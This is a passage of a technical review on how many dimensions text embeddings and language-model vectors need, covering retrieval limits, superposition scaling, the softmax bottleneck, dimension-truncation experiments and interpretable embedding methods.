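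Actual search queries don't cover every possible set of documents. Weller and colleagues give the example of QUEST, a test collection with 325,000 documents and 20 relevant documents per query. It has 3,357 queries, but there are about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of 20 documents. But they argue that users can combine unrelated conditions with "or", so almost any set could be the answer to some request. This is a fair reason to expect trouble as queries become more complicated, but it doesn't show that current embeddings have too few dimensions for current queries.

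### What happens when vectors are trained

Weller and colleagues tested how wide embeddings must be for training to succeed, without using a language model. They treated the entries of the query and document vectors as free numbers and adjusted them by gradient descent, the standard training method of many small corrections, until the two documents in every pair ranked highest for that pair's query. They then added documents until training failed, which happened at 10 documents for a width of 4, 36 for a width of 10 and 626 for a width of 45. A cubic curve fits these results closely. Extended to a width of 4,096, it predicts failure at 250 million documents, which would make even the widest embeddings too small for web search.

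The extrapolation is doubtful because it goes about 90 times beyond the largest width tested and because the failures came from the training method. Five entries are geometrically enough for pairs from any number of documents. Weller and colleagues trained with the InfoNCE loss, which scores each document relative to the others. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each combination of query and document as a separate yes/no decision. The sigmoid loss needed widths close to five, almost regardless of the number of documents, and produced larger margins at a given width. Neither experiment involved language, and Weller and colleagues note that the sigmoid loss usually does worse on text, so it may not have the same advantage in a real search engine.

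For a test with real text, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short descriptions of what people like. The queries have the form "Who likes apples?", and each has exactly two right answers. All of the right answers come from a group of 46 people, and the 1,000 queries cover nearly every pair in that group. A smaller version contains only those 46 descriptions. The table gives the share of right answers that each method found:

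| Method | Representation | In the top 100 of 50,000 | In the top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | one dense vector, width 4,096 | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini Embeddings | one dense vector, width 3,072 | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| GritLM | one dense vector, width 4,096 | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Promptriever | one dense vector, width 4,096 | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one dense vector per token | 54.8% | 83.5% |
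| BM25 | one entry per word | 93.6% | 97.8% |

BM25 is an old search formula based on the bag-of-words, so its vectors are long, sparse and readable. It scores a document by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight. BM25 was both the best method on this test and the most interpretable, so interpretable vectors are not inherently subject to whatever limited the dense models.

Weller and colleagues attribute BM25's success to its high dimensionality, and the dense models' scores generally rose with width. But width cannot fully explain the gap. In the experiment with free vectors, 12 entries were enough for all pairs of 46 documents, and the dense models had at least 1,024. When the researchers trained an embedding model on the test queries themselves, it placed 98% of the right answers in the top ten with only 32 entries. Training on similar queries about other things to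 like put at most 2.8% of the right answers in the top ten. So suitable vectors existed, but the model had not learned a rule for finding them. BM25 doesn't have to learn one because it matches words, and the word "apples" appears in both the query and the right documents.

BM25 is also limited. Each of its coordinates stands for one word, which makes it easy to read, but it registers only that word and not its synonyms. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the smaller collection with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by about 89%, to below that of most of the dense models. Qwen3 Embedding's score fell by 39%.

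Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, extend this diagnosis to more realistic searches. They kept a model's existing document vectors and computed a vector for each query to rank the right documents as high as possible. On nearly all of 20 test collections, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents, even for DistilBERT, a small model with a width of 768. The trained models' own vectors for the same queries rarely retrieved more than half and often less than a quarter.

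The gap seems to come from what the models learn. On BRIGHT, a set of searches that require reasoning, a version of Qwen3 Embedding found 98% of the right documents for the queries it had trained on but only 25% for new ones. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that their training setup accounts for some of the gap, and they chose the ideal vectors using the correct answers. Even so, the document vectors could have supported much better results without more dimensions.

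They also prove that such a gap can be hard to close. In an artificial search task, each document has a code, and each digit of the code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. A small network could solve the task perfectly, but a learner that uses only averages over the training data, as common training methods roughly do, would need exponentially many averages to do better than guessing. An algorithm that examines individual examples solves the same task quickly with ordinary algebra.

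### Why wider language models make smaller errors

Search theory is about singling out documents, but for a language model we also want to know how well a vector can hold many features at once. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies this with a toy model adapted from Elhage and colleagues. The input is a list of up to 10,240 features, of which one is active on average, and some features are more common than others. The model compresses the list into a vector of between 8 and 1,024 entries and then tries to reconstruct the list. Its loss is the squared error of the reconstruction.

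They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how training adjusts the weights. Shrinking the weights at every step produced weak superposition, in which the network gave the most common features directions at right angles and dropped the rest. The loss then depends on how common the dropped features are. If a feature's frequency falls with its rank as 1/rank^1.2, the loss in the ideal case falls as 1/width^0.2, so doubling the width reduces it by only 13%.

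Pushing every feature's direction towards length 1 produced strong superposition, in which the network kept all the features and let their directions overlap. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their dot product, ignoring its sign. For ν directions in a space of m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

Shi and colleagues outline the proof. The dot products form a table with ν rows and ν columns. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the diagonal adds up to ν. The table has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, which also add up to ν. The sum of the squares of m numbers with a fixed total is smallest when the numbers are equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least ν²/m. The squared entries of the table have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. Subtracting ν for the diagonal and dividing by the ν(ν − 1) other entries gives an average squared overlap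 of at least (ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)). The largest overlap is at least the square root of that average.

For 50,000 directions, about the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the bound is 0.031 at a width of 1,024 and 0.015 at a width of 4,096. If every overlap equaled the bound, the directions would be about 88 degrees apart at the smaller width and 89 at the larger. The squared bounds are 0.00096 and 0.00022, so making the vector four times wider reduces the squared bound to roughly a quarter. In general, the squared bound is close to 1/m, where m is the width, when there are many more directions than dimensions.

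Suppose only one feature is active, with strength v. When the network reads off a different feature, it picks up v times the overlap between their directions. The squared error is v² times the squared overlap, or about v²/m. The number of features stays the same as the width m grows, so the total squared error, and therefore the loss, also falls as 1/m. The network can remove some of the error by setting small readings to zero, but this doesn't change the rate.

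The simulations agreed with this argument. For three patterns of feature frequency, the loss scaled as the width m raised to a power between −0.89 and −1.01. But when a few features dominate, with frequency falling faster than about 1/rank^1.5, the rare features account for most of the remaining error and the loss falls faster than 1/m.

Liu and colleagues then analyzed four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the model's final matrix, which converts a hidden state into a score for each token. The average squared overlap between tokens fell roughly as 1/width. The models' loss fitted a constant plus a term proportional to 1/width^0.91, where the exponent is 0.91 ± 0.04. The constant is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, such as the part due to the unpredictability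 of language. Doubling the width cuts the other term by about 47%, close to the 50% that the theory predicts.

The match doesn't show that overlap is the cause. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements are of the final matrix, so they don't show what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Other mechanisms can produce the same exponent. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory in which many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, and averaging them makes the loss fall as 1/width. In the open models, depth also grows with width, so the fit combines the effects of both. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or feature frequencies.

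If the theory is right, wider vectors perform better because their features interfere less, which also makes each feature easier to read off once we know its direction. But at a fixed width, the toy networks with strong superposition had lower losses than those with weak superposition. Under this theory, giving each feature its own entry would therefore make the model worse unless the vector also became much longer.

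### How many features can be active together

Small overlaps cause problems mainly when several features are active at once. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane. If one of them is active, its own reading is correct and the other two are negative, so setting negative values to zero recovers the input exactly. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the vector is zero, just as it is when none is active, so no method of reading the vector can tell these two inputs apart.

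The width a model needs therefore depends far more on how many features are active together than on how many exist. Shi and colleagues review results on how wide a vector must be for every combination of up to k active features to be recoverable from it. If a single fixed linear formula must recover them, the width has to grow almost as fast as k². A more elaborate method, which finds the sparsest explanation of each vector, needs a width of only about k log(n/k), where n is the total number of features. Bangachev and colleagues found a width of the same form for search, and their proofs borrow from the same mathematics.

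So doubling the number of features active together roughly quadruples the width needed in the first case and about doubles it in the second. Reading features from a narrower vector takes more computation, and both results assume we already know the feature directions.

### The softmax bottleneck

The last step of a language model is much like a search, with the final hidden state as the query and the vocabulary as the collection. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of the hidden state with that token's vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of these exponentials.

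Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words and a width of one, where "cat" has the vector −1, "dog" has 0 and "fish" has 1. For a hidden state h, the scores are −h, 0 and h. "Dog" can never be more likely than both other words, because either h or −h is at least zero. Its probability is always the geometric mean of the other two. With these vectors, no amount of training on sentences in which "dog" should come next can make it the model's top prediction.

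The same restriction applies at any width, though it loosens as the width grows. We can put a model's log-probabilities in a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. If the width is d, each row is a weighted sum of the same d vectors, plus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table's rank, meaning the number of independent rows needed to build all the others, is therefore at most d + 1. If the table of true log-probabilities for language has a higher rank, the model cannot match it in every context, however well it computes its hidden states. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. The smallest GPT-2 has 768-entry hidden states, so its predictions can vary in only 768 of the 50,256 independent ways possible for probabilities over its vocabulary.

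This comparison exaggerates the problem, since the probabilities of real language don't vary in every possible way. Nobody knows the true table, so its rank can't be computed. A small width also limits exact probabilities much more than rankings. According to the appendix to Weller and colleagues' paper, reproducing a table of scores takes a width equal to its rank, but preserving the order within each row may take far less. The 1985 result shows that, with unlimited precision, a width of about 200 is enough to rank any 100 tokens above all the others.

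Liu and colleagues' measurements of the matrix where the bottleneck arises offer some recent evidence on how it behaves in practice. Even if the hidden state points exactly along the correct token's vector, the other tokens still receive small positive or negative scores because their vectors overlap with it. When the overlaps are small, the part of the loss that depends on width is proportional to their squares, and so to 1/width. On this account, the final layer's contribution to the loss shrinks gradually as models get wider, and there is no particular width at which the bottleneck disappears. The losses of the open models fall close to a straight line when plotted against 1/width, which is consistent with this account, though the final layer's share of those losses is unknown.

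### Readable coordinates face the same limits

These results apply whether or not the coordinates are readable, because they concern dot products, margins, overlaps and ranks, which do not change when the axes are rotated.

One of the best arrangements for search is readable because it gives each document its own coordinate. With a million documents, its vectors achieve almost exactly the best possible margin for sets of 100, but each vector has a million entries. In their proof, Bangachev and colleagues use a random projection to shorten these vectors to far fewer entries while keeping nearly all of the margin. Each new entry is a random mixture of all the old ones, so it no longer means anything individually. In this construction, shortening the vectors makes the coordinates unreadable and does not improve the margin.

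Short vectors take up less memory and allow faster searches, but the theorems limit what they can represent, even when their coordinates are readable. A list of 30 well-chosen questions may serve a single purpose, but neither it nor a dense vector with 30 entries can return every set of 100 documents with a useful margin. A long, sparse list of readable coordinates, such as BM25's, avoids this limit and can still keep the cognitive load low.

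## How many dimensions trained models use

The minimum widths in the previous section apply to any model, trained or not. To measure how much of its width a trained model uses, researchers mainly either delete entries from its vectors and see how much performance drops, or estimate the intrinsic dimension of a collection of vectors. Both methods usually give numbers far below the width, but they measure different things. If performance drops little after deletion, the remaining entries still hold enough information for the task. A low intrinsic dimension means that, near the vector for any one text, the vectors vary in only a few directions.

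### Shortening text embeddings

Tsukagoshi and Sasano kept the first few entries of each embedding, discarded the rest and did not retrain the embedding models. They used 21 English test sets covering classification, clustering, retrieval and the rating of sentence similarity. Keeping only a quarter of the entries did very little harm, and some tasks needed far fewer. The table gives results for gte-Qwen2, whose embeddings have 3,584 entries:

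| Task | Entries kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 2 | 76.3, against 75.7 for the older E5-large with all 1,024 of its entries |
| Clustering | 128 | a loss of about 0.8 points (E5-large lost about 13 at the same length) |
| Retrieval | 512 | a loss of about 1.5 points |

The classification result is not very surprising, because most of these tests require a yes/no decision, such as whether a film review is positive, and one number is enough to record the answer. gte-Qwen2 also receives a prompt describing the task before it computes the embedding, so the vector can already contain the answer. E5-large receives no such description, and its scores fell steadily as the vectors got shorter.

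Retrieval needs more entries. *When Is 0.1% Enough* (2026) combines deleting entries with rounding the rest to fewer bits. With gte-Qwen2, scores on the other three kinds of task stay nearly flat down to 256 entries, but the retrieval score has already dropped at 1,024. When the vectors shrink to 0.01% of their original storage, all five models tested lose more than half of their retrieval score. At that size, a vector that began with 4,096 entries of 32 bits each would have only 13 bits, enough to distinguish at most 8,192 documents.

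Some developers train their models so that the vectors still work when shortened. In Matryoshka representation learning, the training objective also scores the first 64 entries alone, the first 128 alone and so on. But this training is not the main reason that shortened vectors work. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita et al. (2026) trained five language models as text encoders, each with and without the Matryoshka objective. The versions trained without it did better at almost every length until the researchers had cut about 80% of the entries.

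### Why a random half is enough

Which entries of an embedding are kept has little effect on performance. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita et al. (2025) deleted a random half of the entries from the embeddings of six models and repeated this ten times. On 12 classification tests, the models kept 95% to 98% of their original scores on average. On retrieval, five of the six kept about 95% or more, and the sixth, Contriever, kept 87%.

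The researchers tested three common explanations: that the embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, that the entries duplicate one another, and that a few outlying entries account for most of the performance. None of them fitted the results. For example, further training spread one model's embeddings more evenly through the space, but vectors cut to half length kept the same share of the full-length score as before.

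They then deleted one entry at a time and found many whose removal raised the average score. In Contriever, 498 of the 768 entries had this effect on retrieval. They suggest that a random cut does little harm because it removes harmful entries along with helpful ones. However, the individual effects are tiny. Deleting any one entry from E5-large changed its average classification score by less than 0.001, so chance may partly determine which entries appear harmful or helpful.

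A simpler explanation is sampling. The dot product of two embeddings is a sum with one term per entry, and if no small group of terms dominates, half of them give a good estimate of the total. For two random vectors of length 1 with 4,096 entries, an estimate from half the entries is typically off by about 0.016, and one from eight entries by about 0.35. An error of 0.016 rarely matters when texts differ clearly, but it can reverse the order of two documents with nearly equal scores, which fits the finding that retrieval gets worse first.

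Sampling works only if information is spread across all the entries, as it is when the axes are randomly oriented. In a bag-of-words vector, deleting half the entries would erase half the vocabulary. The mixing that makes an embedding's entries unreadable is therefore part of why embeddings still work after random deletion.

Generating text is much less tolerant. Takeshita and colleagues deleted the first or last half of the final hidden state in two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without retraining them:

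| Test | Llama, full | Llama, half | Qwen, full | Qwen, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 68.1% | 58.0–58.6% | 71.8% | 70.9% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 51.9% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 76.4% | 0.9–1.4% | 76.6% | 1.1–4.5% |

The SQuAD results are weak evidence of how much the models retained. All four shortened versions scored 50.07%, which is the share of questions in the development set that have no answer, so a model that never gave an answer would get the same score. On GSM8K, a model has to write out a solution, and small errors accumulate. If each token had a 99% chance of being right, a 100-token solution would be entirely right only 37% of the time.

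A smaller, selective cut does less damage. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, looked for the entries of the final matrix least related to each token's average probability. They could remove more than 30% of the entries without significantly changing the models' predictions. The largest model they tested, GPT-J, has six billion weights.

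### Two or three entries of BERT

The most extreme result comes from BERT, an older language model with a width of 768. Fukuhata and Kano (2025), in *Few Dimensions are Enough*, fine-tuned it separately for eight tasks, using the full vector each time. They then switched off all but two or three entries of the vector that feeds the final classifier. They tried many random combinations, chose the best on validation data and measured its score on separate test data:

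| Task | All 768 entries | Best two | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence imply, contradict or leave open another? | 83.2 | 75.1 | 78.8 |
| QQP: are two questions duplicates? | 90.1 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 88.7 | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| STS-B: how similar are two sentences? | 88.8 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| MRPC: are two sentences paraphrases? | 77.9 | 76.5 | 76.7 |
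| RTE: does one text imply another? | 67.5 | 65.3 | 69.0 |
| SST-2: is a review positive? | 94.8 | 94.2 | 94.7 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 53.1 | 54.3 | 58.5 |

MNLI is the clear exception and the only task with three possible answers. Two numbers can separate three answers in principle, but only if some pair of existing entries happens to separate them well. Fukuhata and Kano also ran a smaller search for MNLI, trying at most 752 combinations of three entries, compared with up to 75,202 for five of the other tasks. Increasing the number from 75 to 752 raised the MNLI score from 71.2 to 78.8, so a longer search might have closed more of the gap.

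These scores depend on fine-tuning, which changes BERT's internal layers so that the answer appears in the final vector. When Fukuhata and Kano froze those layers and trained only two new ones on top, accuracy on MNLI fell to 54.5 and the CoLA score, a correlation, fell to zero. The experiment therefore shows how few numbers can hold an answer after BERT has computed it using the full width of all its earlier layers.

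### What averages hide

A stable average score can hide serious damage to particular texts. In *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026) compared each text's ten nearest neighbours before and after keeping only the leading principal components. For MiniLM, a small model with 384-entry embeddings, texts kept an average of 63% of their neighbours at 128 components and 38% at 32. A sentiment classifier trained on the embeddings rarely changed its answers, so classification scores alone would not have shown most of this change.

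A text tended to keep its neighbours if most of its vector lay along the retained components, or if its ten nearest neighbours were clearly closer than the next twenty. Both patterns held in all eight settings, which covered older word vectors as well as sentence embeddings. But random noise of matching severity produced a weaker version of one of these patterns, so some texts probably lose neighbours easily under any disturbance.

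The effect on search is less certain. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and articles, using 32 components lowered the average retrieval score by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Queries in sparse regions, where few documents are similar, lost more than queries in dense ones. This link between density and loss did not appear at 32 components on NFCorpus, a medical collection. Query density varied much less there, which could explain the difference, but a test of this explanation was inconclusive. The models tested were also small, with at most 137 million weights.

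### Estimating intrinsic dimension

The common method of estimating intrinsic dimension from each point's two nearest neighbours works as follows:

1. For each point, measure the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest, and calculate the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
2. Assume that the points near it lie evenly on a surface with d dimensions. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere within distance r₂.
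3. Volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of distance. The nearest neighbour therefore has a probability of 1/m^d of being closer than r₂/m, which is the same as the probability that μ exceeds m.
4. It follows that the natural logarithm of μ averages 1/d. If the measured average is 0.05, the estimated dimension is 20.

The estimated number of dimensions can depend on the scale at which we measure it. A sheet of paper looks three-dimensional at distances smaller than its thickness and two-dimensional at larger ones. If we crumple it into a ball, it looks three-dimensional again at still larger distances. Noise in the vectors acts like the thickness of the paper and can inflate estimates that use only the closest neighbours. A more careful method is to estimate the dimension by comparing the distances to the k-th and 2k-th neighbours, repeat this for several values of k, and look for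 a range where the estimate levels off.

The intrinsic dimension also depends on the task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano embedded the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different prompts. For gte-Qwen2, the average estimate was 11 with clustering prompts, 22 with classification prompts and 38 with sentence similarity prompts. For another model, SFR-2, estimates ranged from 16 for clustering to 81 for search queries. The low estimates generally came from prompts for tasks where shortening the vectors has little effect on performance.

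A task can need fewer entries than the embeddings' intrinsic dimension. gte-Qwen2 classified well with two entries, although its embeddings had an intrinsic dimension of about 22 under classification prompts. A classifier can ignore differences between texts that don't affect the label.

### The high-dimensional phase in middle layers

Intrinsic dimension also changes from layer to layer within a language model. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured it in five models (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and roughly seven billion weights. They took 20-token passages from three collections of text and used the hidden state of each passage's last token, the only one that can reflect the whole passage.

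The estimates were in the tens, far below the width. In four of the models, they rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Shuffling the words greatly shrank the peak, and an untrained model had no peak, so it seems to depend on processing meaningful text.

Cheng and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read information from each layer. Around the peak in dimensionality, the classifiers had more trouble recovering a passage's length or exact words. Classifiers for swapped words, incoherent sentences, sentiment and toxicity approached their best accuracy there. This suggests the models represent grammar and meaning most fully after expanding into more dimensions.

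Prediction error was lower when the peak was higher (rank correlation −0.46, p = 0.09) and, more clearly, when the peak started at an earlier layer (0.65, p = 0.01). These correlations rest on only 15 points, one for each combination of model and text collection, and the points are not independent because each model appears three times. Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that restrict the dimension of particular layers, which would show whether the expansion itself improves performance.

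### The claim that good models compress text to ten dimensions

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Dimensional Chasm*, also find expansion followed by contraction. In their account, models first spread their tokens through a "working space" of around 100 dimensions and then compress them to about ten. They draw a different lesson from this pattern, comparing the final figure to the dimension of human semantic space and saying that models with a smaller working space tend to perform better.

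Their method does not use distances between neighbours. They calculate E, the average dot product between different tokens of a text divided by the average squared length of the tokens' vectors. They treat each compressing layer as a projection that removes unrelated parts of the vectors. This shortens the vectors but leaves the average dot product between tokens unchanged, so E rises. Under these assumptions, the dimension d obeys

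E × (d − 1) = constant

To find the constant, they run the same text through a copy of the model with random weights and assume that its vectors fill the whole width. For example, if the width is 2,001 and the random copy has an E of 0.005, the constant is 10. A trained layer with an E of 0.1 then has a dimension of 101, and a final layer with an E of 0.9 has a dimension of about 12.

This calculation makes the ten-dimension result much weaker than it sounds. E cannot exceed 1, so in this example the estimate could not fall below 11, whatever the trained model did. Song and colleagues report that E comes close to 1 in the final layers, so the final dimension is close to one plus the constant, which comes from the untrained copy.

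A high E can also arise without compression. Suppose every token's vector is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1. If the individual parts point in 1,000 unrelated directions at right angles to the shared part, E is 0.9 and the formula again gives about 12 dimensions. A method based on distances would ignore the shared part, because subtracting one vector from another cancels it.

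There is little evidence for the comparison with people. Song and colleagues cite a 2023 study on detecting machine-written text for the human figure. That study estimated the intrinsic dimension of vectors that a language model had computed for each document, so it measured a model's representation of human writing, not how people represent meaning. Song and colleagues also mention the game of Twenty Questions, but twenty yes/no answers amount to 20 bits of information, which a single number could hold if it were precise enough.

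The evidence on performance is narrow too. Song and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5 series, versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further, and models from the Llama and Mistral families, on five texts of 400 to 1,000 tokens. They limited their claim about performance to models of the same size and architecture, and declined to compare Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B because E develops so differently in the two. The comparisons therefore come mainly from versions of Qwen, which differ in training as well as in working dimension, and either difference could explain their performance. The final dimension increased with the number of weights, so the data don't show larger models converging on ten.

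Song and colleagues' claim about performance appears to contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that a higher peak goes with better predictions, but both correlations could hold because the studies differ in method and in the layers they describe. Cheng and colleagues compared different model families using one vector from each of thousands of passages, while Song and colleagues compared closely related models using all the tokens within a few texts. The working space Song and colleagues describe also appears within roughly the first 10% of layers, before the peak begins in Cheng and colleagues' models. Neither correlation shows that changing the dimension would change performance.

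The claim also does not conflict with the evidence that loss falls as width increases. Song and colleagues call their working dimension d_model, the usual symbol for width, but the working dimension is a different quantity. Models with the same size and architecture have the same width, so comparing them cannot show whether a narrower model would do better.

### Why low counts don't produce readable coordinates

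The entries that remain after deletion are unlabeled. Almost any random half of an embedding works, so the half we keep is no easier to interpret than the half we delete. After fine-tuning, we might reasonably label one of BERT's two remaining entries "positive review", but this would only restate the model's answer without identifying which properties of the review led to it.

A low intrinsic dimension doesn't give us a short list of coordinates either, as the earlier example with 1,000 topics showed. The surface the vectors lie on can also curve through many dimensions. The search construction in the previous section gave document t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). These vectors all lie on one curve, so their intrinsic dimension is one, but the curve bends through all four dimensions. With only three entries per vector, a search of a large collection could not retrieve some pairs of documents.

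The useful directions also vary by task. Fukuhata and Kano found that the entries whose removal most damaged BERT's performance differed between tasks. In Takeshita and colleagues' experiments, no entry was harmful on all 13 retrieval collections. Variance is also an unreliable guide to which directions matter. *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (Raunak, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) divided the principal components of 300-entry word vectors into three groups of 100. In the fastText vectors, the top group held 75% of the variance and the bottom group 9%, but the bottom group predicted how deeply nested a sentence's grammatical structure was more accurately (57% against 51%).

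## Interpretable word and text embeddings compared with dense ones

Researchers who want readable coordinates usually start with a list of items whose meanings are known, such as pairs of opposites, topics or questions, because deleting entries from a vector leaves the remaining ones unlabeled. They calculate how strongly each word or text relates to every item, and can then run the same tests on the new vectors and the dense ones. The drop in score from switching depends heavily on the task. It is zero on some classification tests, but in document search it can be most of the score.

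### Words placed between opposites

Psychologists often ask people to rate a word by marking a point between two opposites, such as "hot" and "cold". In *The POLAR Framework*, Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020) built word vectors on the same principle. They started with 300-entry vectors from Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" gives a direction that runs from cold to hot. They calculated such directions for up to 1,468 pairs of opposites. They then gave each word one number per pair, chosen so that multiplying each direction by its number and adding the results gives the word's original vector. Because there are more pairs than entries in the original vector, many sets of numbers work, and the method takes the set with the smallest sum of squares.

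The new vector has almost five times as many dimensions as the old one. It loses no information as long as the pairs together cover every direction of the original space, since anyone with the list of directions can rebuild the original vector. However, the number for one pair depends on the other pairs in the list. If "hot–cold" appeared twice, each copy would get half the value, and a similar pair such as "warm–cool" also takes some of it. A low number for hot–cold therefore doesn't always mean that a word has little to do with temperature.

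On eight tests, including news classification, sentiment and analogies, scores for the Word2Vec vectors changed by between −4.8% and +4.6%. Mathew and colleagues also compared distances between words with people's ratings of how similar the words are. Word2Vec's score fell by up to 12.8% on one of nine word lists, while GloVe's rose on seven, by as much as 21.7%. The conversion stretches some directions and shrinks others, which changes the distances between words. This happened to bring GloVe's distances closer to people's ratings, so the gains probably have little to do with the names of the coordinates. For most tasks about 400 pairs were enough, which is more than the 300 entries in the original vectors.

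### Whether the named axes reduce to three

Many pairs in a list of 1,468 must overlap. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that people's ratings on dozens of such scales mostly follow three underlying ones: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. For example, people tend to rate soft things as kind.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same pattern in the starting token vectors of three Gemma 3 models. They defined each of 28 axes, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, by averaging the directions of ten pairs of opposites. The positions of 301 words on these axes correlated with American survey respondents' ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the axis.

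When Kozlowski and colleagues applied PCA to the 28 scores, the first three components held 40% to 55% of the variance. If the axes were unrelated, three components would hold about 11%, so the axes overlap a great deal. But their conclusion that the scores "effectively reduce" to three dimensions is too strong, because three components leave out about half the variance. In the earlier example with four words, PCA kept 80% of the variance and still put "boys" and "girl" at the same point. The three components also differ somewhat from the psychologists' three. The first is clearly good–bad and the third is roughly active–passive, but the second separates bland words from colorful ones, whereas the psychologists found a weak–strong dimension.

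Even a perfect three-dimensional summary of these scores would cover only the 28 attributes. It would not record whether a word names a city or a chemical element, which a language model also has to represent.

The overlap matters to anyone who wants to use one axis at a time. Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word's vector along one axis and then asked the model about another. For example, they moved "winter" towards "beautiful" and measured whether the model became more likely to call winter kind. These side effects grew in proportion to the overlap between the two axes, reaching about ten percentage points in the smallest model. Transforming the space so that its main directions no longer correlate is an obvious remedy, but it reduced the agreement with human ratings by about 20%, presumably because people's judgments of beauty and kindness are related. Coordinates that match human concepts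 may therefore not be independent, even though independent ones would be easier to interpret.

### Words as short sums of other words

A POLAR vector has a number for every pair, so a reader has to pick out the largest ones. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, instead describes each word as a sum of a few other words. The starting point is a set of 300-entry vectors from FastText, a successor to Word2Vec. The dictionary contains 3,000 common words and 11 grammatical properties, such as being a noun. For each word, after separating out the grammatical part, a program minimises

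(squared error of the sum) + α × (total size of the coordinates, ignoring signs)

The second term penalizes every extra word, so most coordinates are zero. A larger α gives a shorter description and a larger error. At α = 0.35, a word has about 20 non-zero coordinates. For "carbon", these are the 11 grammatical properties and nine words. The words with the largest values are "nitrogen" at 0.79, "fossil" at 0.30 and "wood" at 0.13.

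The cost of the short descriptions varied enormously between tasks:

| Test | Original, 300 entries | Sparse, about 127 non-zero | Sparse, about 20 non-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 85.4% | 87.5% | 86.5% |
| What kind of answer does a question need? | 84.2% | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Analogies ("man" is to "king" as "woman" is to what?) | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Analogies after converting back to 300 entries | – | 83% | 33% |

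The classifiers did at least as well with the sparse vectors as with the original dense ones, probably because a simple classifier with about 3,000 inputs can draw finer distinctions than one with 300. When Templeton converted the sparse vectors back to 300 entries, the classifiers did worse than with the originals, so the conversion had lost some information.

Accuracy on analogies fell for two reasons. With 127 non-zero coordinates, converting the vectors back to dense ones restored most of the accuracy. The vectors still contained the information, but adding and subtracting them and looking for the nearest word works badly in the new coordinates. With 20 non-zero coordinates, converting back helped only a little, so the vectors had lost most of the information the task needs.

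A coordinate's label can also mislead. The film-review classifier gave a large positive weight to the coordinate labelled "shall". Templeton found that "henceforth", "herein" and "hereafter" scored highest on it. The coordinate appears to track a formal, old-fashioned tone, which is rare in angry reviews. The positive weight was therefore reasonable, but a reader could not have worked out why from the label alone.

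### Scoring sentences by category

Social scientists often analyse texts with a lexicon, a list of words sorted into categories such as family, money or anger. A program counts how many words from each category a text contains. The counts are easy to interpret but don't reflect context, so the program treats "bright" the same way in "bright student" and "bright light".

Lin and Morency (2023), in *SENTECON*, kept the categories and replaced the counting. They averaged the dense embeddings of all the words in a category, and scored a sentence by how close its own embedding was to each average. With 52 categories from LIWC, a widely used lexicon, this produces 52 readable scores. They then trained a linear model to predict labels from the scores, and compared it with a linear model trained on the full embedding from MPNet, the language model they used throughout:

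| Test | 52 categories | Full embedding | 52 categories, MPNet fine-tuned | Full embedding, MPNet fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short film reviews (SST) | 86.5% | 89.5% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Sentiment of long film reviews (IMDb) | 84.2% | 89.2% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Emotion in TV dialogue (MELD) | 47.7% | 58.9% | 57.2% | 59.8% |

On the last test, the 52 categories did no better before fine-tuning than always guessing the most common emotion, which would score 48.1%. Building the categories from lines of similar dialogue raised the score to 54.6%.

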